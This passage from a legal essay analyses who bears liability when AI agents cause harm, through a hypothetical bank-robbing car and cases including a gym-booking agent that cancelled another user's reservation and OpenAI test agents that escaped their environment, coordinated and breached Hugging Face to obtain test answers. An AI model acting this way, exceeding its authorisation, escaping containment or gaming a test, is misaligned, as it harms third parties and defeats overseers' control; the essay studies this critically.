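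Sony dealt with its customers only at the moment of sale, whereas companies that sell AI agents often run them on their own servers, where they can monitor what the agents do and change them for every customer at once. In that respect they look more like Cox, which had a continuing relationship with its subscribers. Ochoa criticises the Cox majority for ignoring this difference between a product and a service, because a service provider can learn which customers are misbehaving and stop serving them. The majority evidently didn't think a continuing relationship was enough to make Cox liable.

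Cox, however, only carried the traffic, whereas the maker of an agent supplies the system that does the harm. The older film case, *Kalem*, is therefore a closer match than any of the later ones. When the studios relied on it, the U.S. Supreme Court answered that the film company had supplied the infringing work itself, not just a means of infringing. Likewise, the maker of a car that commits robberies itself supplies more than transport for a robber.

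### Gun files and a chatbot

Two American lawsuits from 2026 involve products at opposite ends of the range. Both descriptions below follow the states' complaints, so they are allegations.

The California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, from February, concerns websites that offer free computer code for making guns on a 3D printer. The sites had files for more than 150 designs of guns and prohibited accessories, and did not check whether visitors had a manufacturer's licence. State employees downloaded one design and followed the instructions to make a working handgun. Printing the frame took about seven and a half hours, and assembly took another hour. One kit was aimed at Californians, and its instructions described it as legal in the state. California says it isn't, because printing a gun there requires a licence.

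Gatalog's files have a lawful use, since a licensed manufacturer could print from them. If the Betamax test applied, the defendants could at least argue that this use is substantial. California relies instead on two statutes. Since 2023 one has banned giving such files to people without a licence, and since 1 January 2026 the other has made it unlawful to knowingly, wilfully or recklessly promote or facilitate unlicensed gunmaking. A legislature can therefore remove the tool-maker's defence for a particular product by specifying who may have it.

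ChatGPT, the product Florida is suing over, is about as general as a product can be. In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed on 1 June, the state sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. The gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and when the student union was busiest. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to operate his handgun.

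By the three premises, ChatGPT looks like the getaway car, since it has an enormous range of lawful uses, the gunman chose to kill, and the advertisements that Florida describes were for running a 2,000-acre farm or a family tamale business. It isn't a perfect match, because ChatGPT can answer questions that help someone plan a crime, such as when a bank is busiest, and a car can't. The defence also doesn't settle the question of foreseeability, which is whether OpenAI should have expected and guarded against a user like this.

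Florida has also framed its case so that pointing to lawful uses doesn't directly answer it. It is suing under a statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance, and a product that helps millions of people can still be mis-sold. The state cites the breadth of ChatGPT's advertised uses as evidence that the company promised too much. A wide range of uses makes the first premise easy for any maker of a general system to prove, but a company that markets its product for nearly everything can't easily call an ordinary request a misuse.

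| Product | Substantial lawful uses? | Did the maker promote the unlawful use? | Did a person choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax recorder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grokster's and StreamCast's software | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Cox's internet service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gatalog's gun files (as alleged) | Some, for licensed makers | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT in the Florida shooting (as alleged) | Yes | No | Yes |
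| Robber car | Yes | No | No |

As the last column shows, every real defendant in the table had a human user who chose the unlawful act. Nobody had reason to dispute the premise that fails for the robber car, which is probably why the courts said so little about it in the copyright decisions.

### The whole car or the one skill?

The robber car easily passes the lawful-use test when we test the whole car, because driving has lawful uses. The bank's lawyer would want to test its skill in robbing banks, which did the damage. The maker added that skill on purpose, and the lawful uses of driving don't seem to be a reason to excuse it.

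The carmaker can make a decent case for judging the whole product. In 1984 the Court considered the Betamax as a complete machine, and in 2026 it considered internet access in general, with all its uses. If courts could pick out one function and describe it narrowly enough, no product would pass. For example, a record button pressed during a Disney film only copies that film. Makers also need to know in advance whether a product is lawful to sell, and they can't if a court may later divide it up in whatever way suits the claimant.

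The bank's best answer is that judging only the whole product makes the test far too easy to pass. Someone selling a device for opening other people's safes could pass by attaching it to a radio, because the radio has lawful uses. The patent statute behind the Betamax decision also covers selling a component "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, and BankRobberGym exists to make a component of roughly that kind.

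The wording of *Cox* gives some support to both sides. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* notes that the phrase "tailored to infringement" seems to be new, since it appears in neither *Sony* nor *Grokster*. The majority defines it as having no substantial lawful use, which favors the carmaker. But the summary in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* describes a service "primarily designed for infringement", which suggests that the designer's aim matters. The difference is important when a skill designed for robbery also has a lawful use.

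This last point is a problem for the bank, because even when a court judges the robbing skill on its own, the skill passes the test: it is capable of a substantial lawful use, testing banks that agree. The bank would have a stronger argument under the other wording in the 1984 opinion, about wide use for legitimate purposes. Nobody who buys a car for errands uses the robbing skill lawfully, because none of them has a bank's permission.

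Judging the skill by itself seems right when the maker could have left it out. Sony couldn't easily have sold a recorder that taped baseball but refused to tape Disney, since one function did both jobs. The carmaker could have sold a car that drives and doesn't rob. Product-defect law also considers whether a safer version was practical, but has its own test for that. The skills are harder to separate in software agents, because finding a flaw to repair it starts the same way as finding it to break in. However, the commenter who invented BankRobberGym used to hunt for flaws in the Linux kernel and mostly didn't write working attacks for them. Evidently a person can have one skill without using the other, and a maker that wants a court to judge its agent as a whole should have to show that the two can't be separated in the agent.

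Even then, it matters who is buying. The test under California's gun-code statutes is whether the person receiving the files has a licence, not whether the files have a lawful use somewhere. If a court applied the same test to the robbing skill, the carmaker could sell it to hired testers with the banks' agreement, but could not point to a lawful use when it put the same skill in a family car.

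## Ordinary use and the user's share of responsibility

Most people who buy the robber car for errands have never heard of BankRobberGym. A court dividing the blame for a robbery would ask what the driver's instructions allowed the car to do and what the driver knew when giving them.

### What "take me to the bank" authorises

Lawyers already use agency law to interpret short instructions to human helpers. An agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and has authority to do whatever the principal has permitted. No principal can list every step, so the agent also has implied authority to do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aim, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's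 behalf but has no authority to sell a house.

Riedl and Desai (2025) discuss a less clear-cut case in *AI Agents and the Law*. You ask an assistant to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The post office charges $75 and a courier charges $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, the assistant may reasonably pick the courier. If the assistant spends $150, it owes the extra $50 because you never authorised that spending.

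By this test, the driver has authorised the car to choose a route, park and probably pay for parking. A robbery is neither necessary nor incidental to withdrawing cash, and no reasonable chauffeur would think the driver was asking for one. Riedl and Desai add that a principal's authority never overrides the law, so a driver couldn't validly authorise a robbery even by asking for one explicitly.

### Three drivers who say the same thing

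Suppose three drivers say the same sentence to the same model of car. One knows nothing about the training, one has read warnings, and one hopes for a robbery.

The unaware driver has met their duty of ordinary care to the bank. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and asking a car to go to the bank isn't careless. It isn't criminal either. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Krook concludes that this user has no criminal intent and isn't liable.

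The unaware driver still has a duty afterwards to return the cash, report what happened and not wipe the car's records. Keeping the money could raise the agency-law doctrine of ratification, which the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* defines as affirming an act someone else has already done, so that it counts as if authorised from the start. Ratification requires that the other party was an agent or claimed to be one, so a court might not extend it to a car, but the bank could still demand its money back.

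A warned driver's responsibility depends heavily on what the warning said. A line in the manual saying that the car "may take unexpected actions" is too vague to act on. But a careful person who had read a news report that this model has robbed banks when asked for cash would walk to the bank, or at least keep the car from acting without approval. A driver who read that report and used the car as usual was probably negligent, or reckless if the danger actually came to mind.

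Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, proposes a "negligence shield", under which a user is responsible for an AI system's wrongs only if the user was at least reckless. Otherwise, the company that put the system on the market is responsible. He argues that ordinary people don't understand these systems and that fear of lawsuits would stop them from experimenting. The shield does not apply if the user has technical expertise in AI, has seen the same system do something similar before, or deliberately chose a system obviously designed to be dangerous. Krook, by contrast, would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

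Pearson suggests that a company could make every new user sit through a tutorial, which would give them enough knowledge to lose the shield. This is a weakness in his proposal, because a carmaker could then warn all its unaware drivers with a short video and go on selling the same car.

The hopeful driver says the words to get a bank robbed. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime can be guilty of it. Krook retells the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. The hopeful driver would be using the car in much the same way, and also owes the bank for the entire loss.

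This would be hard to prove, because all three drivers gave the same instruction and a recording of it wouldn't distinguish them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts rely mainly on the log of everything the user and the system did. The log would help if it showed that the hopeful driver had asked the car about its training the evening before. Without something like that, the prosecution may have little evidence.

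### The gym class waitlist

The closest real case involved much lower stakes. On 10 August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as a personal assistant. OpenClaw, created by Peter Steinberger, is open-source software that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars, email and payment services for its user.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the story of Andrew, who found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked the agent to do it. Minutes later, the agent reported that it could book him into classes several weeks ahead (other accounts say months), well past the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

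The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this successfully on the first person on the waitlist and told Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he asked it to undo the cancellation, but it said it couldn't add the person back. He later had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw.

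The user was plainly an unaware driver when he asked for the bookings. By the time he asked about the waitlist, the agent had told him it could get round the gym's limit, so he had at least some warning of how it worked. He also worked for a company that sells AI products, so he might lose Pearson's shield. But he seems only to have asked a question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes him as asking the agent to move him up, whereas in Schneier's version he asks whether it could be done. A human assistant who heard that question would look up the rules or ring the gym, not cross out a stranger's name to see what happened. Even read as a request, his question authorised the agent to move him up only by legitimate means.

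The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, took a similar view the next day. It said the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly when it may affect other people. Andrew told reporters that he didn't beat himself up about it but took it as a warning, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

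Four parties could have prevented the cancellation.

| Party | Part in the incident | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, the user | Gave the agent access and asked about the waitlist | Requiring his approval for every change, or stopping after the first report |
| Steinberger, who created OpenClaw | Supplied the software that let the model act on the website | A confirmation step before anything that affects another person or can't be undone |
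| Anthropic, the model maker | Supplied the model that chose the step | Training the model not to cancel other people's bookings, even as a test |
| The booking-software developer | Left cancellations open to anyone | Checking that whoever cancels a reservation owns it |

The ownership check is basic, and it is the surest of these because it works against every agent and every dishonest human. The developer's mistake puts the developer at fault too, but it doesn't clear anyone else, just as an unlocked door doesn't give anyone permission to take what is inside. Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any software like OpenClaw, and that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse such behaviour. His answer shifts attention to the model, which someone in his position has a reason to do, but it doesn't explain why his software allowed an irreversible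 change to a stranger's booking without asking.

No source shows that anyone trained the model to do this, or that practice at hacking made it more likely. Based on the public facts, Anthropic is in the position of the maker of the surprise car rather than the robber car. Anthropic didn't respond to Engadget's request for comment.

Readers were sceptical of the story because of Andrew's job, but later evidence makes it more believable. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) summarises an experiment by the security company Aikido, which built an imitation booking site with the same flaws and ran OpenClaw on it with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent got round the booking limit in nine of ten runs, and twice it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, names Opus 4.6 as the model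 in the original case too, though Steinberger said nobody had specified the exact model. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, but they make it hard to dismiss the original cancellation as a fluke.

### Whether agency law fits software

Agency law is hard to use to decide whether Andrew is responsible for what his software did on his behalf. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A car isn't a person and can't agree to anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability usually argue either that there was no agency relationship or that the agent went beyond its authority. A user of software can always make the first argument.

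A court could still borrow the rules by analogy, but the answer would depend on which ones it chose. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer wasn't careless. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside that scope when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The robber car took the money because its driver wanted cash, so if the car were the driver's employee, the unaware driver could well owe the bank for the whole loss.

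Yao avoids this result by comparing the system to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor sets the goal but not the methods, and generally isn't liable if those methods are wrongful. The driver likewise chose a destination and had no say in how the car would obtain the cash. Yao applies this to a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. In Yao's view, a general request like his shouldn't authorise a commitment of that size, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make it without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

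Yao instead compares a system that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Employers aren't liable for what employees do on a frolic. If the car dropped its passenger at the bank and drove off to rob a jeweller, that would be a frolic. Robbing the bank to get cash for the passenger is an unauthorised means to an authorised end, so the contractor comparison applies. Either way, liability moves from the user to the company that built or deployed the system.

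Yao's result seems right for the unaware driver, but the analogy supports it less than it appears to. A human contractor who robs a bank can be sued and jailed, but Riedl and Desai point out that this threat doesn't work on software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that because an AI agent can't owe anyone a duty, the law has to place the duty elsewhere. Pearson thinks the comparison fails, since users don't control an AI system the way a principal controls an agent, and the company behind the system usually has more control than they do.

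Agency law helps determine what an instruction permitted, but it is a poor guide to who should pay when the system does something else, because human agents are among those who pay, which the system cannot do.

### The defence California has removed

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California civil cases have not been able to defend themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. Assembly Bill 316 created this rule by adding section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not assert as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

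The bar is narrow, and a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, a defendant may also show that other people or companies were partly at fault. The statute doesn't make anyone liable, and the bank must still prove its case in the usual way.

The banned argument is close to the permitted ones. A company may not argue that its car decided by itself to rob the bank, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have expected the car to do so. The maker of the surprise car needs that second argument. It helps the maker of the robber car much less, because that company's own training records are the best evidence against it. So the statute probably matters most against companies whose only defense is that the car acted independently.

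The rule also covers users, because its text includes anyone who "used" the system. The unaware driver therefore can't blame the car either, but doesn't need that defense because they took ordinary care.

### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

If the machine itself is not held responsible, several people and companies may still be at fault. American courts commonly handle this through comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. A recent case about a car shows how this works.

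In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

Carscoops quotes Tesla's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, which left 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone has to pay. McGee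 had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) includes the Chamber's brief against the verdict and lists the case as pending, which it still was in August.

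*Benavides* still helps the bank's case. McGee was plainly careless in taking his eyes off the road at speed, but the jury put a third of the blame on the company because its design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. The unaware driver did nothing comparable, so the maker of the robber car should expect to owe much more than a third.

### Splitting a loss of $100,000

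A company often stands between the maker and the user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists four parties who might share responsibility: the model maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. The legal scholar Anat Lior tells Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear most of the responsibility, but companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

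Suppose the carmaker sells its self-driving system to a car-hire firm, the integrator, which installs it in its fleet. The system came with a setting that asks the passenger to approve anything unusual. The integrator switched this off because customers found it annoying. A customer asks for cash, the car robs a bank of $100,000, and nobody recovers the money. A jury might divide the loss like this:

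| Who hired the car | Maker | Integrator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware driver | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Warned driver | $60,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Hopeful driver | $20,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 |

The figures are invented, and another jury could reasonably choose others. The maker pays most in the ordinary case because the robbery began with its training, and it was the party that knew about the gym. The integrator pays a substantial share because it removed a cheap safeguard. The warned driver risked one bank's money, which is a much smaller risk than the companies took with every bank in town.

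The hopeful driver's row is the most debatable. Under the tool-maker's defence, the driver would bear the full $100,000, since a person chose the crime. The table assigns the companies a quarter of the loss, on the view that it was careless to hire out a car that would rob a bank for anyone who asked.

Several further facts would change the payments:

- Under Pearson's shield, a warned driver who was merely negligent would pay nothing. The $15,000 would go to the integrator, because he would hold the company that takes the product to market responsible.
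- If the bank had left its vault open and the jury put 10% of the fault on the bank, it would recover only $90,000. California's rule reduces a claim so far as the victims brought the injury on themselves through their own carelessness.
- If the integrator went bankrupt in the unaware driver's case, the bank might lose $30,000. Where the law makes the defendants jointly and severally liable, however, the bank can collect the whole $100,000 from the maker, which then has to pursue the integrator for its share.

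The table has no column for the car. If a jury could assign half the fault to the car, the bank would lose half its compensation, because the car has no assets.

### Terms of use, and why they don't bind the bank

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss instead of leaving a jury to divide it. They usually do this through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses. If the integrator had indemnified the maker in the unaware driver's case, the bank would collect $70,000 from the maker, the maker would claim it back from the integrator, and the integrator would end up paying the full $100,000. Two businesses with lawyers can sensibly make such a bargain, and the price of the system may reflect it.

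Companies can attempt the same with customers through terms of use. Under the hire agreement, customers might accept responsibility for everything the car does on their instructions and agree to indemnify both companies. Taken literally, this would make the unaware driver owe $100,000 for asking to go to the bank. A court might well refuse to enforce such a term against a consumer who didn't know what it covered. Yao would give some weight to a waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a user's decision to switch an agent to autonomous mode after a clear explanation. That could increase the user's share of the fault, but it wouldn't give the system permission to harm other people, and the design could still be defective.

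Terms that few people read also make poor warnings. If the only mention of robbery is deep in a long hire agreement, a customer who ticked the box to accept it is, in practice, still in the same position as the unaware driver.

None of this affects what the bank can claim. A contract binds the people who agreed to it, in person or through someone acting for them. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners were bound by terms printed on packs of roof shingles that roofers working for them had ordered and opened. The court held that permission to buy the shingles included permission to accept the seller's terms. The bank isn't bound in this way because nobody in the hire car was working for it.

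The bank can therefore sue the maker as if the hire agreement didn't exist. If the bank wins, the maker pays first and then tries to recover the money under the indemnity, but the customer who hired the car may not have $100,000.

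## Whether a testing purpose excuses the maker

The maker's most sympathetic answer to the bank's claim is that it built BankRobberGym for a good reason, which was to sell lawful tests of bank security. That answer could mean at least three things:

- The training claim: a company may teach a car to rob banks if its aim is to test banks.
- The testing claim: the same aim excuses harm the car does while the company is still training or testing it.
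- The sale claim: the aim also excuses harm the car does after the company has sold it for errands.

The makers of the tester's car, the escaped car and the robber car all ran the same gym for the same reason. When training ended, they differed in little except their plans. If the training claim holds for one of them, it probably holds for all, so it can't explain why we might blame one maker more than another. The claim also excuses less than it seems to, because a maker that may train a dangerous system must still contain it, just as a zoo that may keep a tiger must still stop it from escaping.

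### What makes a break-in a test

Penetration testers attack buildings and computers for a living, which would be a crime without permission. Their work is lawful mainly because the owner of the target consents. That consent is limited to particular targets, times and methods. Supervision is more a matter of good practice than of law, but it matters a great deal when something goes wrong, because somebody must be able to confirm the job to the police or call it off.

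Suppose a bank agrees to let the tester's car try to take marked notes from its vault on Tuesday night. If the car dents the vault door, the bank has probably accepted that risk, and the contract may well specify who pays for the repair. If the car runs over a passer-by on the way in, the passer-by hasn't accepted any risk. If it finishes early and robs the bank next door, that bank is in the same position as the victim of the robber car.

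In all of these cases the maker's purpose is equally good, and only the consent varies. A firm that tests banks purely for the money is on the right side of the law when it has permission, and an idealist who robs a bank to expose its weak locks is not. So the testing claim is true of the tester's car only as far as the bank's consent reaches. It fails for the escaped car, whose victim never agreed to a test. The robber car's maker can hardly use it at all, because the robbery happens after the testing has ended. (The maker could say that it is still testing the car on its customers, but that would be an admission rather than a defence.)

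### The Iowa courthouse arrests

Consent can be unclear even when everyone means well. Early one morning in September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed the men to impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms.

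The testers said they had found a door unlocked, shut it, and then opened the lock with a plastic cutting board pushed through a crack. They waited for the police and showed the deputies a letter listing officials who could vouch for them. The deputies seemed satisfied until the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He thought using the cutting board broke the rule against forcing doors. One official on the list didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins.

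Leonard had them jailed for nearly a day on felony burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

Ownership of the building was part of the problem. Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that some things belonged to the state and some to the county, and that his firm hadn't understood the difference. The Associated Press (2019) reported that an inquiry for the courts found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision, but no deception or ill intent. The investigators thought the court system could probably authorise tests of its courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but they weren't sure about the rest of the building.

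Iowa's chief justice then banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry in the courts' security tests. His order, described in the Associated Press's *Supreme Court Prohibits Courthouse Security Test Break-ins*, also requires that a lawyer review each contract and that court administrators consult local officials.

The dispute outlasted the charges by six years. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) puts the settlement at $600,000 and notes that Leonard still insisted that only he could authorise such a test. The testers say in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirms their work was authorised, and that the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Court officials had told legislators that they did not expect this. A settlement isn't a ruling, so it doesn't establish who was right about the contract, though a county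 confident of its case would probably have paid less.

The argument had little to do with purpose, which is the most helpful point for the case of the car. The inquiry accepted that the testers and their client meant no harm, but the men still went to jail because people disagreed about who could consent and to what. The maker of the robber car would be in a far weaker position. It has no contract with the bank and no letter of authorization, and nobody at the bank is expecting a call about a test.

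### Scope when the tester is software

A human tester can call the client about an ambiguous instruction, but an AI agent often can't or doesn't, so whoever runs the test has to set the test's limits in advance. Two incidents that OpenAI (2026) described on 4 August suggest how easily this goes wrong.

The security firm Irregular was testing AI models, including OpenAI's, in hacking exercises against fictional targets. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address, and a model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

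The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave its agents a list of the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It also gave them internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, but it didn't explain how they were allowed to use it. The institute counted 19 events in which agents took actions involving real outside accounts and services, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

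The owner of the outside system did not consent in either case. The wrong address looks like an honest mistake, and the missing instruction like an oversight that better wording might have prevented. Both are still failures by the people running the test, and it would be odd to make the website's owner bear the damage because the testers were doing useful work.

### Good-faith research without permission

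American policy does sometimes accept purpose in place of consent, and this is the maker's best legal support. Many researchers look for security holes in products and websites without asking the owner. That exposes them to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US federal law against breaking into computers. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases where the evidence shows that the accused was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research.

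The policy counts work as such research only if it meets all of its conditions. The person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public. The researcher must use what they learn primarily to improve the safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Looking for security flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research.

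A researcher who notices that a cutting board opens a bank's door, tries it once, takes nothing and writes to the bank would have a good chance of avoiding federal charges for the computer equivalent. This does little to excuse the maker of the robber car, because its car took the cash, and did so to complete an errand, not to test anything. The maker of the escaped car has a slightly better excuse, since it really was engaged in testing. But it was testing its own car and had no interest in finding or fixing the real bank's weaknesses.

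The Justice Department's policy also guides only federal prosecutors. It doesn't change the statute, bind state prosecutors, or stop the owner of a computer from suing, so even a researcher who qualifies may have to pay for a server that crashed during the research. A maker that wants its testing purpose to excuse it from paying the bank is asking for more protection than the policy gives researchers who do no deliberate harm and report what they find.

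### Whether defenders need working attacks

If the BankRobberGym commenter was right that training a model to build attacks has no valid purpose, the maker can't justify the training as a form of testing. If finding flaws were enough to defend against attacks, the maker could have trained a car to inspect banks without training it to rob them.

There is a decent case that finding flaws isn't enough. An owner with a long list of flaws needs to know which are dangerous, and a working attack settles that better than an opinion does. In the ExploitGym tests, fewer than a third of Claude Mythos Preview's successful attacks survived standard defences. A repair team that had seen only a list of the flaws wouldn't have known which ones to fix first. (It shouldn't ignore the rest, since a better attacker might get past the defences.)

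Flaws that look minor on their own can also be serious in combination. OpenAI (21 July 2026) argues that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do, understand how those weaknesses can be chained together, and repair them at machine speed. Attacking a system is also a good way to check a repair, because the owner can rerun the old attack to see whether it fails.

Evidence from building security tests supports the same conclusion. De Mercurio and Wynn say they got into every site they were hired to enter, often by trivial means, and found weaknesses that had probably existed for years. They complain that Iowa's later restrictions on testing have left blind spots. They have a financial interest in this claim, since they now run and work for a company that sells such tests, but a purely visual inspection probably would not have found the trick with the cutting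 board.

However, repairing a flaw mostly requires knowing where it is, as the commenter's own work on the Linux kernel suggests. A report that describes a flaw lets the owner fix it, and nobody needs to train a machine to exploit thousands of them. Attack skills also work against everyone, including owners who can't repair their systems quickly. And some of the defensive work that AI does is quite different from attacking. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team used its own open-source models to reconstruct what an intruder had done.

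A maker might add that others will train models in the skill anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of its own. If so, defenders who refuse to practise against such attacks will first face them when they are real. That seems a fair reason to train the skill into a model used for testing, but it is a poor reason to put it in every model released for ordinary use, because the argument depends on such models being dangerous to release.

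The commenter's claim of "no valid purpose" therefore seems too strong. Building attacks seems to help rank flaws and check repairs, which makes the training claim plausible, though it is hard to say how much this adds beyond a good search for flaws. But the benefit goes only to owners who want their own systems tested, and it gives the maker no reason to care less about where the system is used afterwards.

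Teaching a skill is different from measuring it, though arguments about the gym often fail to distinguish the two. A developer may need to know how well a model can break into computers even if the developer would rather it couldn't. OpenAI says it runs such tests to help decide which safeguards a product needs. Measuring a skill is easier to defend than deliberately training it, because the model may have the skill whether or not anyone tests for it.

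### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, during a test officially meant to measure their hacking skill. OpenAI was running the test, ExploitGym, on several models, mainly an internal research model that it never meant to release. To find the upper limit of the models' skill, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters that block risky hacking in its products. The agents left their test environment and broke in to look for material that would help them pass the test.

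The agents obtained test solutions and a limited amount of private data. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 separate actions, according to Hugging Face's interim technical report, as quoted by state attorneys general. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib says that around 700 agents took part.

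Some agents considered permission in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and noted that it could be risky, but continued because it might serve the goal. Another stopped because its task covered a practice target, not the real Hugging Face. A fellow agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation and continued. This was weaker permission than the Iowa testers had, because their letter came from a branch of state government that may not have controlled the whole building, whereas the agent that posted "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face's systems. A few other agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

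Kevin Frazier, a law professor who hosts the podcast, compares such an evaluation to crash-testing a car. Salib accepts the comparison only if the car knows it is being tested, conspires with thousands of other cars to cheat, and commits crimes to do it. That condition affects how much care the maker must take. A fence might protect people well enough in an ordinary crash test, where physics determines the car's path, but the maker may be careless to rely on the same fence when the car looks for a way out.

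### Which safeguards the purpose explains

The testing purpose explains some of what OpenAI did. A model that refuses every hacking task will score zero however skilled it is, so anyone who wants to measure the skill has to remove the refusals, or at least weaken them.

The testing purpose explains why the refusals were off, but not why nobody was watching the agents. OpenAI had programs that read agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Because they only raise alarms, they wouldn't have lowered any scores. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

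OpenAI can fairly reply that it had tested the isolated environment and relied on it, and that the agents got past it through weaknesses nobody knew about. Hindsight makes the missing monitor look more obvious than it may have been. But a company that removes one safeguard for a good reason would normally want to strengthen the others, and an environment built to hold an unusually capable attacker is a poor place to rely on a single wall. (Some early signs had also reached an internal team in May, which bears on what the company should have expected.)

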